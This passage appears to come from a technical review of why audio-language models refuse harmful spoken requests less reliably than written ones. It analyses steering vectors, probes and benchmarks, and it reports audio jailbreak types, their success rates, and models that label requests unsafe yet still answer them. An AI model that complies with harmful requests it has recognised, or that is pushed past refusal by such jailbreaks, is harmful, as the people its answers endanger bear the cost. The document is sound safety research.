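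For Kimi-Audio, the first vector raised this score from 61.4% to 68.8%, so the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 22.8 to 37.6 points. The attack success rate suggests that the model refused fewer harmful requests. If so, its refusal rate for harmless requests fell by about 15 points more than its rate for harmful ones.

This explanation is an inference from the published formulas, since Lin and colleagues report no test with the opposite sign. A simple test would be to subtract the same vector. If attack success then fell, the vector from speech would be a usable safety direction after all.

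### The vector with the expected sign

The vector's sign can't explain the second failure. The vector was computed as refused minus complied, which is the right order for increasing refusals, and Guo and colleagues used the same contrast on text. Yet it raised attack success in four of the five instruction-tuned models.

Voxtral, the exception, gave fewer harmful answers with the second vector, but it also refused harmful speech less often. Refusal rates for the three newer models can be calculated from the published scores. The second vector lowered the rate from 43.6% to 8.4% in Qwen2.5-Omni, from 91.6% to 48.8% in Qwen3-Omni and from 43.2% to 36.0% in Voxtral.

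Steering did not clearly work on the version of Qwen2-Audio without instruction tuning either. The model's balanced score was near 50% with and without steering, so it refused harmful and harmless requests about equally often.

These refusal rates are rough because Lin and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases, including common ones like "avoid" and "It's important to note". For Kimi-Audio with the first vector, at least 10% of answers must have counted as both refusals and successful attacks. Still, the second vector appeared to reduce refusals under both phrase matching and the automated judge, so a judging error is an unlikely explanation.

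Small samples could explain some of the failures, because averages over few requests are noisy. If the 100 fitting requests resembled the test requests, Qwen3-Omni would have complied with only about 7 of them, and Kimi-Audio with about 16. But attack success rose the most for Qwen2-Audio, which refused 62% of the harmful test requests. That rate suggests it refused about 60 of the fitting requests and complied with about 40.

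Where the vector was added may also matter. The researchers fitted it at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its first word, but added it during generation. If steering began only after the first word, it could not have influenced that choice. However, Lin and colleagues applied their text-derived vector the same way with better results, so the procedure doesn't always fail.

A reversed subtraction in the code would also produce this pattern. The main text gives the expected sign, but the appendix mentions the comparison without giving its order. There is no direct evidence of such an error, and running the vector with both signs would show whether one occurred.

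Lin and colleagues also report no test of either vector on typed requests in these models, so they can't show that speech makes the method fail. If a refused-minus-complied vector fitted on typed requests also reduced refusals of typed requests, the problem would lie in the method or the small set of examples.

### What the plots can establish

Lin and colleagues explain the failures with t-SNE plots of Qwen2-Audio's representations. Written harmful and safe questions overlap in the shallow layers and separate in the intermediate layers. Spoken harmful and safe questions are already separate in the shallow layers and remain so. The researchers infer that speech has no shared region through which steering could move a request from harmful to safe.

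To draw such a plot, t-SNE gives each activation $\mathbf{h}_i$ a set of neighbour probabilities,

$$p_{j|i} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

and then looks for positions on a flat map that give similar probabilities. The algorithm chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. As a result, dense and sparse groups can look equally compact, and the width of a gap has no fixed meaning.

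Two distinct clusters suggest that most points have neighbours from their own group. Overlap is harder to interpret, because written harmful and safe questions could differ consistently along one direction in the shallow layers and still overlap on the map if larger differences in subject determine which questions are neighbours. The AUROC of a linear probe at each layer, for both speech and text, would better test where harmful and safe questions become separable.

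The result can also depend on the settings. *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (2026) used t-SNE to compare real and synthetic speech and found the same pattern across several random seeds and three neighbourhood sizes. Lin and colleagues report no such check for their plots.

Harmful and harmless inputs can form separate clusters for reasons other than harm. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, harmful and harmless recordings separated clearly in the activations of WavLM, a speech encoder, because the harmful recordings contained speech synthesis artefacts and the harmless ones were natural speech. The same recordings overlapped heavily in the activations of Whisper. Synthesis artefacts can't explain Lin and colleagues' plots if both groups came from the same synthesiser, but their rewritten questions might still differ consistently in length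 or phrasing. *False Sense of Security* (2025) shows that wording can dominate plots of text models too, as harmful prompts clustered with harmless versions that kept their structure.

Even if the early separation is real, it wouldn't prevent steering. Steering adds the difference between the two groups' average activations, which exists whether or not the groups overlap and moves an activation by the same amount either way. Whether behaviour changes depends on how later layers respond. Written questions also separate at intermediate depth, yet Lin and colleagues regard steering as feasible there.

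Early separation of harmful and harmless speech does not rule out a shared direction. In Foo and Lee's tests of Qwen2.5-Omni, the two were already separable at layer 8, yet the text-fitted direction still transferred to speech. The harmless requests were templated, which probably made the early separation easier.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because audio passes through a 32-layer encoder before it reaches the language model. The encoder has already combined information from across the recording, while the word embeddings of a typed question enter the language model one by one. Speech might separate earlier because it has had more processing, rather than because the model represents harm differently. Neither the plots nor the steering results test this.

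### Similarity scores that ignore the gap

Lin and colleagues also measured the difference with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares the arrangement of items in two sets of activations. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the activations of paired items, then linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle HKH,\, HLH\rangle_F}{\lVert HKH\rVert_F\,\lVert HLH\rVert_F}, \qquad K = XX^\top,\quad L = YY^\top,$$

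where the matrix $H$ removes each set's average. The score is 1 when the two sets have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall scale.

The linear CKA between harmful and safe inputs was 0.672 for text and 0.063 for speech. Lin and colleagues take this as confirmation that the spoken groups lie far apart. But CKA subtracts each group's average before comparing them, so it can't measure the distance between them.

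When each request is represented by one number, linear CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose three harmful requests have the values 1, 2 and 3, and their safe versions have 11, 12 and 13. The groups don't overlap, but CKA is 1. If the safe versions instead have 1, 3 and 2, the groups cover the same range and CKA is 0.25.

The low score for speech therefore means that the activations for harmful questions are arranged differently relative to one another than the activations for their safe rewrites. For instance, two harmful questions with similar activations may have safe rewrites whose activations are far apart. That could make a single steering vector less reliable, since the change from harmful to safe would vary more from pair to pair. The score doesn't measure whether the average change affects refusal or how speech compares with text.

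### Speech and text compared layer by layer

In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same questions in speech and text. They matched stretches of speech to the corresponding text tokens and computed CKA between every speech layer and every text layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, similarity was low in the early layers and higher across a broad band of middle layers. The pattern was less distinct in LLaMA-Omni, and Qwen2-Audio had no clear band.

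This could explain part of the disagreement about safety directions. Lin and colleagues' plots come from Qwen2-Audio, while the transfer and cosine results that support a shared direction come from Qwen2.5-Omni. But it can't explain all of the disagreement, because both of Lin and colleagues' vectors also raised attack success in Qwen2.5-Omni. Foo and Lee's results would predict this for the first vector, but the second vector's failure in that model remains unexplained.

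The other differences between the studies are less helpful:

- Both Lin and colleagues and Foo and Lee fitted their vectors at the last prompt position, so the fitting position can't explain why they disagree.
- Lin and colleagues' harmless questions are close rewrites, which should leave fewer irrelevant differences in the vector than Foo and Lee's templates.
- Lin and colleagues paired each recording with a typed request for detailed steps. Yang and colleagues found that an instruction of this kind greatly increased Qwen2-Audio's harmful answers to speech, so this setup may not represent speech alone.

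Middle-layer similarity also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. On a puzzle that requires following a chain of true and false statements, Qwen2.5-Omni was right 89.6% of the time with text and 52.0% with speech. Hsu and colleagues found that the two versions of a question diverged in the last six layers. In those layers, the model preferred the correct answer more strongly in whichever medium it answered correctly. A refusal signal could likewise match across text and speech in the middle layers but have a different effect later.

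Making speech activations more like text activations does not always help. When Hsu and colleagues adjusted the speech activations at the input layer to match the mean and spread of those for text, accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 62.3% to 46.8%. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the three speech vectors that least matched their text tokens in a model based on Llama 3.1. Matching the direction of the text vectors raised accuracy on spoken questions from 45.8% to 49.2%, but matching their length lowered it to 42.9%. Some differences between speech and text seem to reduce accuracy, while others may carry information the model needs.

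The relationship between speech and text activations also doesn't change consistently with depth. Xiang and colleagues averaged activations over each whole request and found that the cosine similarity between speech and text rose through the layers of all their models. The Euclidean distance rose too, which can happen if activations grow longer with depth. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity fell with depth in Phi-4-Multimodal. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* reports that, in a model that also generates speech, activations decoded mostly to text tokens in the middle layers but to speech tokens in the first few and last few.

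### Whether general similarity predicts refusal

Text and speech can have the same refusal direction even if their representations have low overall similarity. A shift at right angles to that direction, however large, leaves the projection onto it unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, such a shift could move the harmful request from (4, 5) to (24, −10), which would lower the cosine between its written and spoken versions to 0.28.

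High cosine similarity can also hide the loss of the refusal signal. Suppose every activation has a third coordinate of 100, representing something all prompts share. A written request at (4, 5, 100) and a spoken one at (1, 1, 100) then have a cosine similarity above 0.99, even though the spoken request has the same refusal projection as a harmless one.

Xiang and colleagues' results are a rough test of this in practice. They trained speech models from Llama and Qwen2.5 backbones, either updating the whole backbone or training small added matrices (LoRA), and compared text and speech scores on five tests. Average cosine similarity explained 75% of the variation in the overall gap between text and speech scores with LoRA and 39% with full training.

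One of the five tests measures refusal of harmful AdvBench requests. The table's last column gives the average gap on the other four, calculated from the published scores.

| Backbone and training | Training steps | Refusal, text (%) | Refusal, speech (%) | Refusal gap (points) | Average gap on other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA | 2,000 | 88.1 | 32.2 | 55.9 | 27.9 |
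| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA | 10,000 | 88.1 | 84.4 | 3.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, full | 2,000 | 96.7 | 77.5 | 19.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 2,000 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 6.0 | 20.6 |

The last three rows have similar gaps on the other tests, but their refusal gaps range from 3.7 to 19.2 points. In the LoRA model, the refusal gap almost disappeared between 2,000 and 10,000 steps, while the average gap on the other tests shrank by only a third. A model can evidently refuse spoken requests almost as reliably as written ones even if it answers ordinary questions much less accurately when they are spoken than when they are written.

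The low refusal rate at 2,000 steps probably reflects poor comprehension. At that point the LoRA model scored 25.7% on a spoken four-option multiple-choice test, close to chance. By 10,000 steps it scored 40.0%, still far below the 75.4% it scored with text. AdvBench requests are blatant, so recognising a few words may be enough to trigger a refusal, whereas answering a question correctly usually requires understanding all of it.

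## The view that models register the harm but do not refuse

A model that gives a harmful answer to a spoken request may have failed to extract the harmful meaning, perhaps because it misrecognized a word or missed how the words fit together. Or it may have represented the harm internally and answered anyway. Both cases lack an effective refusal signal. Better speech processing could fix the first failure but would do little for the second.

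### Harm and refusal at different token positions

The best evidence that harmfulness and refusal signals can occur separately comes from text models. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two token positions in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first was the last token of the user's instruction, and the second was the last template token, where Arditi and colleagues and many others look for refusal. Activations at both positions can depend on the whole request.

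Deleting the template tokens that follow the instruction lowered refusal of AdvBench requests from 100.0% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This drop prompted interest in the first position, since part of the refusal signal seems to form only when the model processes the template tokens.

To find out what each position represents, the researchers needed requests for which harm and refusal disagree. They used harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" financial options. They then scored each activation by whether it was more similar to the average refused harmful request or to the average answered harmless one:

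$$s^{(\ell)}(\mathbf{h}) = \cos\big(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}^{(\ell)}_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}^{(\ell)}_{\text{answered harmless}}\big).$$

At the end of the instruction, the score followed harm rather than refusal. Harmful requests that the models had answered mostly scored above zero, and harmless requests they had refused mostly scored below it. At the last template token, this pattern reversed and the score followed refusal, though in Llama 2 only in the later layers. However, the answered harmful requests may have differed between the two positions. For the first position, the researchers could find them by prompting without the template tokens, which makes refusal rarer. With the template tokens, the models refused almost all AdvBench requests, so the researchers added requests from another safety test, SORRY-Bench. Differences between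 these sets of requests may explain part of the reversal.

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. The cosine similarity between them was about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one could make Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, up to 94% of the time for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the other. To distinguish the two directions' effects, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No".

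The normal answer for harmless requests is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. Adding the harmfulness direction switched many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The comparison was slightly uneven. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question, but added the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had little effect otherwise. The refusal direction could therefore have directly affected which answer word the model chose. Even so, the opposite effects are good evidence that the two directions are not interchangeable.

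#### How often the harm signal survives

Jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes or role-play templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harm score stayed high in some cases. Persuasive rewording sometimes pushed the harm score below zero too. So even in text, some jailbreaks seem to succeed because the model no longer represents the request as harmful.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm score, which gives a rough idea of how common each kind of failure is. The detector averages the score over all layers and labels a request harmful if the average is positive. It caught 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. By this measure, more than 40% of the failures in each of the two newer models lacked a clear harm signal.

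The detector may also have missed signals that were there. On one set of sexual content, its accuracy for Qwen2 rose from 21.5% to 94.1% after the researchers added about 50 examples of that kind to the harmful average. They found that harmfulness directions differ considerably between categories of harm, more than refusal directions do. A low score can therefore mean that the examples used to fit the detector covered the wrong kinds of harm.

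None of these experiments used speech. In a spoken request, the closest equivalent to the end of the instruction is the last audio vector, which may cover only the silence after the final word. Researchers would have to check which position carries the harm signal before using the method on audio.

### Reading risk and refusal at each layer

*AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar split in six audio-language models: Qwen2-Audio, VITA-1.5, Ultravox v0.5, Phi-4-Multimodal, Voxtral Small and Gemma 4 E4B. The tests used audio jailbreaks, including altered recordings, obscured or translated requests, and dialogues between several speakers.

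For each model, they collected harmful inputs it had answered unsafely and benign inputs it had answered safely. They recorded the activation at the last input token in every layer, trained a linear probe for each layer, and measured each probe's AUROC on held-out inputs. If the model had failed to register the harm, the probes should have separated the two groups poorly.

They measured refusal while the model wrote its answer. Billa had decoded intermediate activations into words to look for a transcript, and Liao and colleagues used the same idea to look for refusal openers. At each layer and each of the $T$ generated tokens, they converted the activation into probabilities over the vocabulary and added up the probabilities of a fixed set of refusal openers $\mathcal{R}$:

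$$R^{(\ell)}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)}\big)_r.$$

Here $W$ is the matrix that maps activations to vocabulary scores. In Qwen2-Audio, the AUROC rose through the middle and late layers, while the refusal probability stayed near zero even in the late layers. Liao and colleagues plot these curves without giving exact values, and report a similar pattern for the other five models. They call the mismatch the "risk-to-refusal gap".

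#### Why the refusal curve is flat

The refusal probability is low largely because the researchers selected harmful inputs that had all produced unsafe answers. A model writing such an answer will rarely give much probability to "I'm sorry". The flat curve confirms that the model complied, but it can't show at which layer refusal failed. The early part of the curve is even less informative, since activations in early layers may not decode into sensible words whether or not the model goes on to refuse.

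Averaging over the whole answer lowers the value further. If refusal openers have a probability of 0.4 at the first token and zero at the next 99, the average is only 0.004, even though the model came close to refusing. The measure can detect refusals, since it rose sharply in late layers after Liao and colleagues' defence made Qwen2-Audio refuse more often. But the refusal probability at the first token alone would better measure how close a model came to refusing.

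It would be more useful to plot the same curves for harmful recordings that the model refused. If refusal probability rose at a certain layer for those recordings but not for the successful jailbreaks, that would suggest where the two diverge.

The case for a harm signal therefore depends on the probes. They read the last input token, where Zhao and colleagues found that answered harmful requests resemble harmless ones. The two results are compatible, because a trained probe can use a small difference that barely affects overall similarity. But that difference might not be harm. Foo and Lee also found that removing even an easily readable contrast at an early layer can have almost no effect on refusal.

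### Recognising harm or recognising a jailbreak

The main objection is that the probes may have learned what a jailbreak sounds like. Liao and colleagues trained their defence on jailbreak recordings and on ordinary benign prompts read by a speech synthesiser. If the probes used the same sources, the jailbreak and benign recordings differed in length, phrasing, sound quality and number of voices, as well as in harm.

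Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 12.55% of 1,490 recordings in one benchmark, 16.70% of 946 in another and 42.45% of 1,364 multi-speaker dialogues in the third. These published figures give a rough estimate of 924 successful jailbreaks, of which 579, or 63%, were dialogues. A probe that only detected a second voice could have separated most of these jailbreaks from single-speaker benign prompts.

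The same calculation for Ultravox gives about 154 successful jailbreaks, of which only about five are dialogues. If its curves do resemble Qwen2-Audio's, the number of voices can't be the whole explanation, though other differences in wording or sound still could be.

Experiments on text show that a probe can respond to sentence patterns rather than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data failed on harmless requests with the same sentence patterns as harmful ones, such as a question about making a bomb changed to ask about making bread. A probe for Qwen2.5-14B correctly classified 99.5% of the original AdvBench test but only 26.4% of these harmless versions. Its accuracy on the harmless versions rose to 99.8% when the researchers rephrased them to remove the pattern.

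The same experiments also somewhat support the view that models register harm. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-14B correctly classified 99.4% of the harmful AdvBench requests. A model can evidently have the information needed to recognise harm even when a probe has learned something else.

#### What the held-out benchmarks answer

Liao and colleagues tested whether their method transfers to unfamiliar jailbreaks by training on two of the three benchmarks and testing on the third. The method combines a risk detector, which reads a middle layer, with adapters that strengthen refusal in later layers. Across all models and benchmarks, the average unsafe rate fell from 17.9% to 2.6%, so the method had learned more than the style of a single benchmark. The transfer was weaker for Voxtral Small, whose unsafe rate fell from 18.9% to 10.3% on one benchmark and from 22.8% to 13.2% on another.

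But these results are for the detector and adapters together, and the adapters alone can produce most of the reduction in unsafe responses. A version of Qwen2-Audio that applied the adapters to every input, without the detector, had unsafe rates of 0.3% to 2.2% on held-out benchmarks, compared with 0.0% to 0.8% with the detector. A low unsafe rate is therefore weak evidence that the detector recognised harm.

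The detector made a bigger difference on a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words. Refusals rose by 5.3 points with the detector and by 21.9 points without it, so the detector does more than react to words like "kill". But the XSTest recordings were plain synthetic speech, like the benign training data, so a detector that reacted to anything unlike a plain synthetic prompt would pass this test and also transfer to a new jailbreak benchmark.

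Matched controls could separate harm from style more directly:

- Harmless requests could go through the same audio processing, framing and dialogue format as the harmful ones. A probe for harm should score them low.
- A probe trained only on plain harmful and harmless speech could be tested on jailbreaks. It would have had no chance to learn their style.
- Within one type of jailbreak, researchers could compare recordings that the model refused with those it answered. If the model registers the harm equally well in both, they should have similar harm scores and differ mainly in the refusal score.

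Foo and Lee's subject-matched pairs are a partial precedent for the first control.

### When the risk is in the voice or the setting

VoxSafeBench offers behavioural evidence that a model can detect a reason for caution and ignore it. In its second tier, Wang and colleagues used requests whose words are harmless but whose sound makes an ordinary answer unsafe, such as a child asking how to use a power drill or someone with slurred speech asking for directions to drive home. A text model and a human reviewer first checked that each transcript was harmless on its own.

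The models received a general reminder that the voice and background might matter. An answer counted as safe only if it mentioned the cue and then gave a warning, redirected the user or declined. The researchers also asked each model directly about the same audio, for example whether the speaker was a child or an adult. Separately, they tested the request with the cue written out, as in "The speaker is a child".

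| Model and cue | Identified cue when asked (%) | Safe answer, cue heard (%) | Safe answer, cue written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, child's voice | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, slurred speech | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, child in background | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, angry voice | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni reasoning, child's voice | 92.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 |
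| Qwen3-Omni reasoning, slurred speech | 81.6 | 25.9 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni reasoning, child in background | 96.0 | 49.3 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni reasoning, angry voice | 48.0 | 1.3 | 22.0 |

The contrast is even greater for Qwen3-Omni without reasoning, which identified 90.0% of the children's voices but gave safe answers to only 0.5% of the requests. Wang and colleagues call this a "speech grounding gap".

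This view doesn't explain every failure. With angry speakers, both models in the table usually answered unsafely even when the anger was stated in writing, although the best text model responded safely 88.8% of the time. The two models seem not to have learned to calm the situation first. Kimi-Audio and Mimo-Audio identified a child's voice only about 1% of the time, so they probably missed that cue.

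Scores near 1% on a question with two possible answers also suggest that every clip in this test contained a child's voice. If so, a model that always answered "child" would score 100%, and the test would need adult voices as a control. A direct question also directs the model to the relevant cue. A correct answer shows that the audio representation kept the cue, but the model may not have used it when handling the original request.

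#### Why this differs from a harmful request read aloud

When someone reads a harmful request aloud, the harm is in the words, so refusal learned from text can act on it. In the second tier, even a perfect transcript gives no reason for caution. A model might have a refusal direction that works equally well in text and speech and still fail because it was never trained to respond differently to a child's voice.

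A model can have one of these abilities without the other. Qwen3-Omni refused nearly all explicitly harmful spoken requests but nearly always failed to give a safe answer to a child. Results from the second tier therefore can't show whether models register the harm in explicit spoken requests and then fail to refuse.

### Jailbreaks that models label unsafe and still answer

The benchmark's first tier addresses that question more directly. Wang and colleagues asked models to label single-message jailbreaks as safe or unsafe and, in a separate test, measured how often the models refused them. If both tests used the same prompts, a model that labels a share $U$ of them unsafe and refuses a share $R$ must have labelled at least $U - R$ of them unsafe but not refused them. The last column of this table gives that minimum for English.

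| Model and medium | Labelled unsafe (%) | Refused (%) | Labelled unsafe but not refused, minimum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, text | 87.9 | 43.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni, speech | 88.7 | 44.2 | 44.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, text | 78.4 | 17.4 | 61.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, speech | 71.6 | 47.7 | 23.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, text | 81.3 | 24.3 | 57.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, speech | 80.1 | 29.4 | 50.7 |

These models often failed to refuse jailbreaks that they could label unsafe. The labels are limited evidence that the models recognized the harm, because all of the prompts were unsafe and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The pattern also did not hold for Kimi-Audio, which refused 63.3% of the spoken jailbreaks but labelled only 27.7% unsafe.

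The minimum is almost the same in text and speech for Qwen3-Omni, and lower in speech for both Gemini models. A gap between recognising harm and refusing it may explain why jailbreaks succeed, but these figures are not evidence that speech causes or widens that gap.

The gap between registering harm and refusing can explain why a model complies with speech when it would refuse text only if the harm signal stays about as strong in speech while the refusal signal weakens. Measuring Zhao and colleagues' harm and refusal scores on matched pairs that a model refuses in text but answers in speech would test this. If the harm score also fell, the model would have lost some of the harmful meaning before deciding whether to refuse.

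## The view that audio training is at fault

The way developers trained the model could explain both a missing harm signal and a missing refusal signal. One version of this view is that they gave it too few spoken examples of refusal. The other is that later audio training changed the backbone's weights and weakened refusal itself.

Testing these versions means comparing the original backbone with the finished model on written requests, and written with spoken requests in the finished model, as *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (2025) does for question answering. The predictions for refusal are:

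| Explanation | Backbone, written | Finished model, written | Finished model, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few spoken examples | Refuses | Refuses | Often complies |
| Audio training weakened refusal in general | Refuses | Complies more | Complies more |
| Audio training weakened refusal of speech only | Refuses | Refuses | Often complies |

The last row is a narrower form of the second version. If every spoken example in training comes with a helpful answer, a model could learn to answer any spoken request. This explanation makes the same predictions as the first row, so telling them apart requires checkpoints saved during audio training. Refusal of spoken requests would start low and stay low if examples were missing, but would rise and then fall if later training had weakened it.

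### Written refusal in LLaMA-Omni

Foo and Lee excluded LLaMA-Omni because it refused almost no harmful spoken requests, but they give no refusal rates for written ones. In *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) measured refusals of 520 AdvBench requests in both spoken and written form, using stock phrases to identify refusals. They also tested a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the speech and Llama 3.1 8B, the backbone of LLaMA-Omni, responds to the transcript.

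| Model | Backbone | Refusal, written (%) | Refusal, spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper pipeline | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.54 | 98.08 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.46 | 11.35 |
| DiVA | Llama 3 8B | 99.23 | 98.27 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen 7B | 96.73 | 96.73 |
| VITA | Mixtral 8x7B | 95.19 | 26.73 |
| Mini-Omni2 | Qwen2 0.5B | 92.88 | 57.50 |

LLaMA-Omni refuses written requests at least as often as its backbone does, so a general weakening of refusal can't explain the 11.35%, although a small loss might not show up on requests as blatant as these. Its training did damage other text skills. On a test of following formatting instructions, its accuracy on written prompts was 45.38%, compared with 73.91% for the backbone.

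Poor comprehension doesn't explain it well either. LLaMA-Omni scored close to chance on a spoken four-option test (27.47%), but so did DiVA (25.49%), which refused nearly all harmful requests. The two models also received almost the same ratings for their answers to everyday spoken questions, 3.70 and 3.67 out of 5.

In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same gap by counting harmful answers to 246 requests. LLaMA-Omni's attack success rate was 9.6% for text, 58.9% for synthetic speech and 57.5% for human recordings. A model that gives harmful answers this often has understood many of the requests. *SPIRIT* (2025) conflicts with these results, listing 0.0% for LLaMA-Omni on unaltered speech. A different choice of questions or judge might explain the difference, but in the other three studies the model either rarely refused harmful speech or often answered it.

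### What frozen backbones can test

DeSTA2.5 refused 87% of Foo and Lee's harmful spoken requests. Its developers froze the backbone, so audio training can't have weakened refusal by changing the backbone's weights. Foo and Lee don't report the model's refusal rate on written requests either. The closest figure is the 96.54% that Chen and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B, which should also apply to DeSTA2.5 if its developers used the same version. But the two studies used different requests and counted refusals differently, so the 9.5-point difference doesn't measure how much speech reduces refusal.

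Ultravox, which has a frozen backbone but no written transcript to rely on, refused 83% of the same requests. A model with a frozen backbone can evidently still refuse spoken harmful requests fairly reliably.

Changing the backbone may not explain the difference, though. LLaMA-Omni also differs from both models in its adapter and training targets, and Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of the requests even though its developers retrained the whole model. A fair comparison would require training the same adapter on the same data twice, once with the backbone frozen and once with it unfrozen.

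### Evidence that audio training weakens written refusal

In their red-teaming study, Yang and colleagues gave the same written questions to two audio models and to Qwen-7B-Chat, which they treated as the backbone of both. With a prompt asking for detailed steps, 7.09% of attempts succeeded against Qwen-7B-Chat, 19.49% against Qwen-Audio and 10.93% against Qwen2-Audio. With spoken questions, the rates were 56.65% for Qwen-Audio and 28.11% for Qwen2-Audio. About three quarters of Qwen-Audio's total increase over the text model, and four fifths of Qwen2-Audio's, therefore came with the switch from text to speech within the same model.

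The remaining increase looks like damage from audio training, but only if the comparison uses the model that Qwen2-Audio was built from. Chen and colleagues list its backbone as Qwen-7B, which is also the name of the version without chat training. If the developers started from that version, Qwen-7B-Chat is a separate model built from the same base, with its own safety training, and the difference may have nothing to do with audio.

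In *Is Text All You Need?* (2026), adapting a Qwen2.5 model to speech lowered its score on following written instructions by 12.01 points but raised its score on a common-sense test by 2.26. *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis* (2025) traces losses in text ability to a shift in which weights matter for text. Neither result shows whether refusal also suffers, so it needs to be measured separately.

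### Retraining three generations of Qwen audio models

More direct evidence comes from fine-tuning finished models. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni on spoken questions accompanied by a short written prompt. They froze the audio encoder and added LoRA matrices to the backbone.

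For comparison, they also tried four kinds of supervised fine-tuning. The ordinary kind used 1,400 spoken questions, some harmful and some harmless, each with a complete safe answer. Their own method moved the last-layer activation from which the model predicts its first word. The method used 700 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless rewrite that changed only a few words. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them.

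The researchers first asked each model to refuse the harmful questions, by adding a written note that they violated safety policy. They then averaged the difference between the resulting activations and those for the harmless rewrites:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{h}_0(x_n^{\text{harmful}}, \text{note}) - \mathbf{h}_0(x_n^{\text{harmless}})\big).$$

This difference may include the topic of the question as well as refusal. To reduce that, they kept only the coordinates that most increase the model's score for "I", the usual first word of "I'm sorry", and set the rest to zero. With $\mathbf{s}$ for the result, the training target for each question was

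$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{target}}(x) = \begin{cases}\mathbf{h}_0(x) + \mathbf{s} & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful,}\\ \mathbf{h}_0(x) - \mathbf{s} & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless.}\end{cases}$$

Training minimised the squared distance to these targets, plus a penalty for changing the weights. The first three numeric columns show attack success rates, and the last shows refusals of harmless questions.

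| Model and training | Speech with written prompt (%) | Text only (%) | Speech only (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio, original | 56.65 | 19.49 | – | 1.14 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.86 | 36.29 | – | 0.40 |
| Reshaped activations | 7.54 | 0.46 | – | 2.51 |
| Qwen2-Audio, original | 28.11 | 10.93 | 6.17 | 1.31 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.66 | 36.11 | 19.83 | 0.74 |
| Reshaped activations | 5.94 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 2.06 |
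| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 10.0 | 13.09 | 8.63 | 1.66 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.0 | 24.0 | 12.74 | 0.29 |
| Reshaped activations | 2.06 | 2.69 | 1.66 | 2.17 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on speech made all three models less safe on written questions, and Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate for text more than tripled. This is good evidence that training on audio can weaken refusal in the backbone, even when the training set includes harmful questions with safe answers. But the experiment did not include a matching run on written versions of the questions, so the damage may have come from training on complete answers rather than on audio. Over-refusal also fell, which fits this explanation because it suggests that the models became more willing to answer questions of any kind.

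The same result complicates the claim that models simply lack spoken safety examples. Adding such examples made Qwen2.5-Omni's answers to speech more harmful, so what models learn from the examples matters as well as how many there are. As a baseline for their own method, the researchers used another kind of fine-tuning, which used the paired questions and trained only the first word of the answer. It lowered Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate on speech with a prompt to 2.63%, but raised over-refusal to 10.11%.

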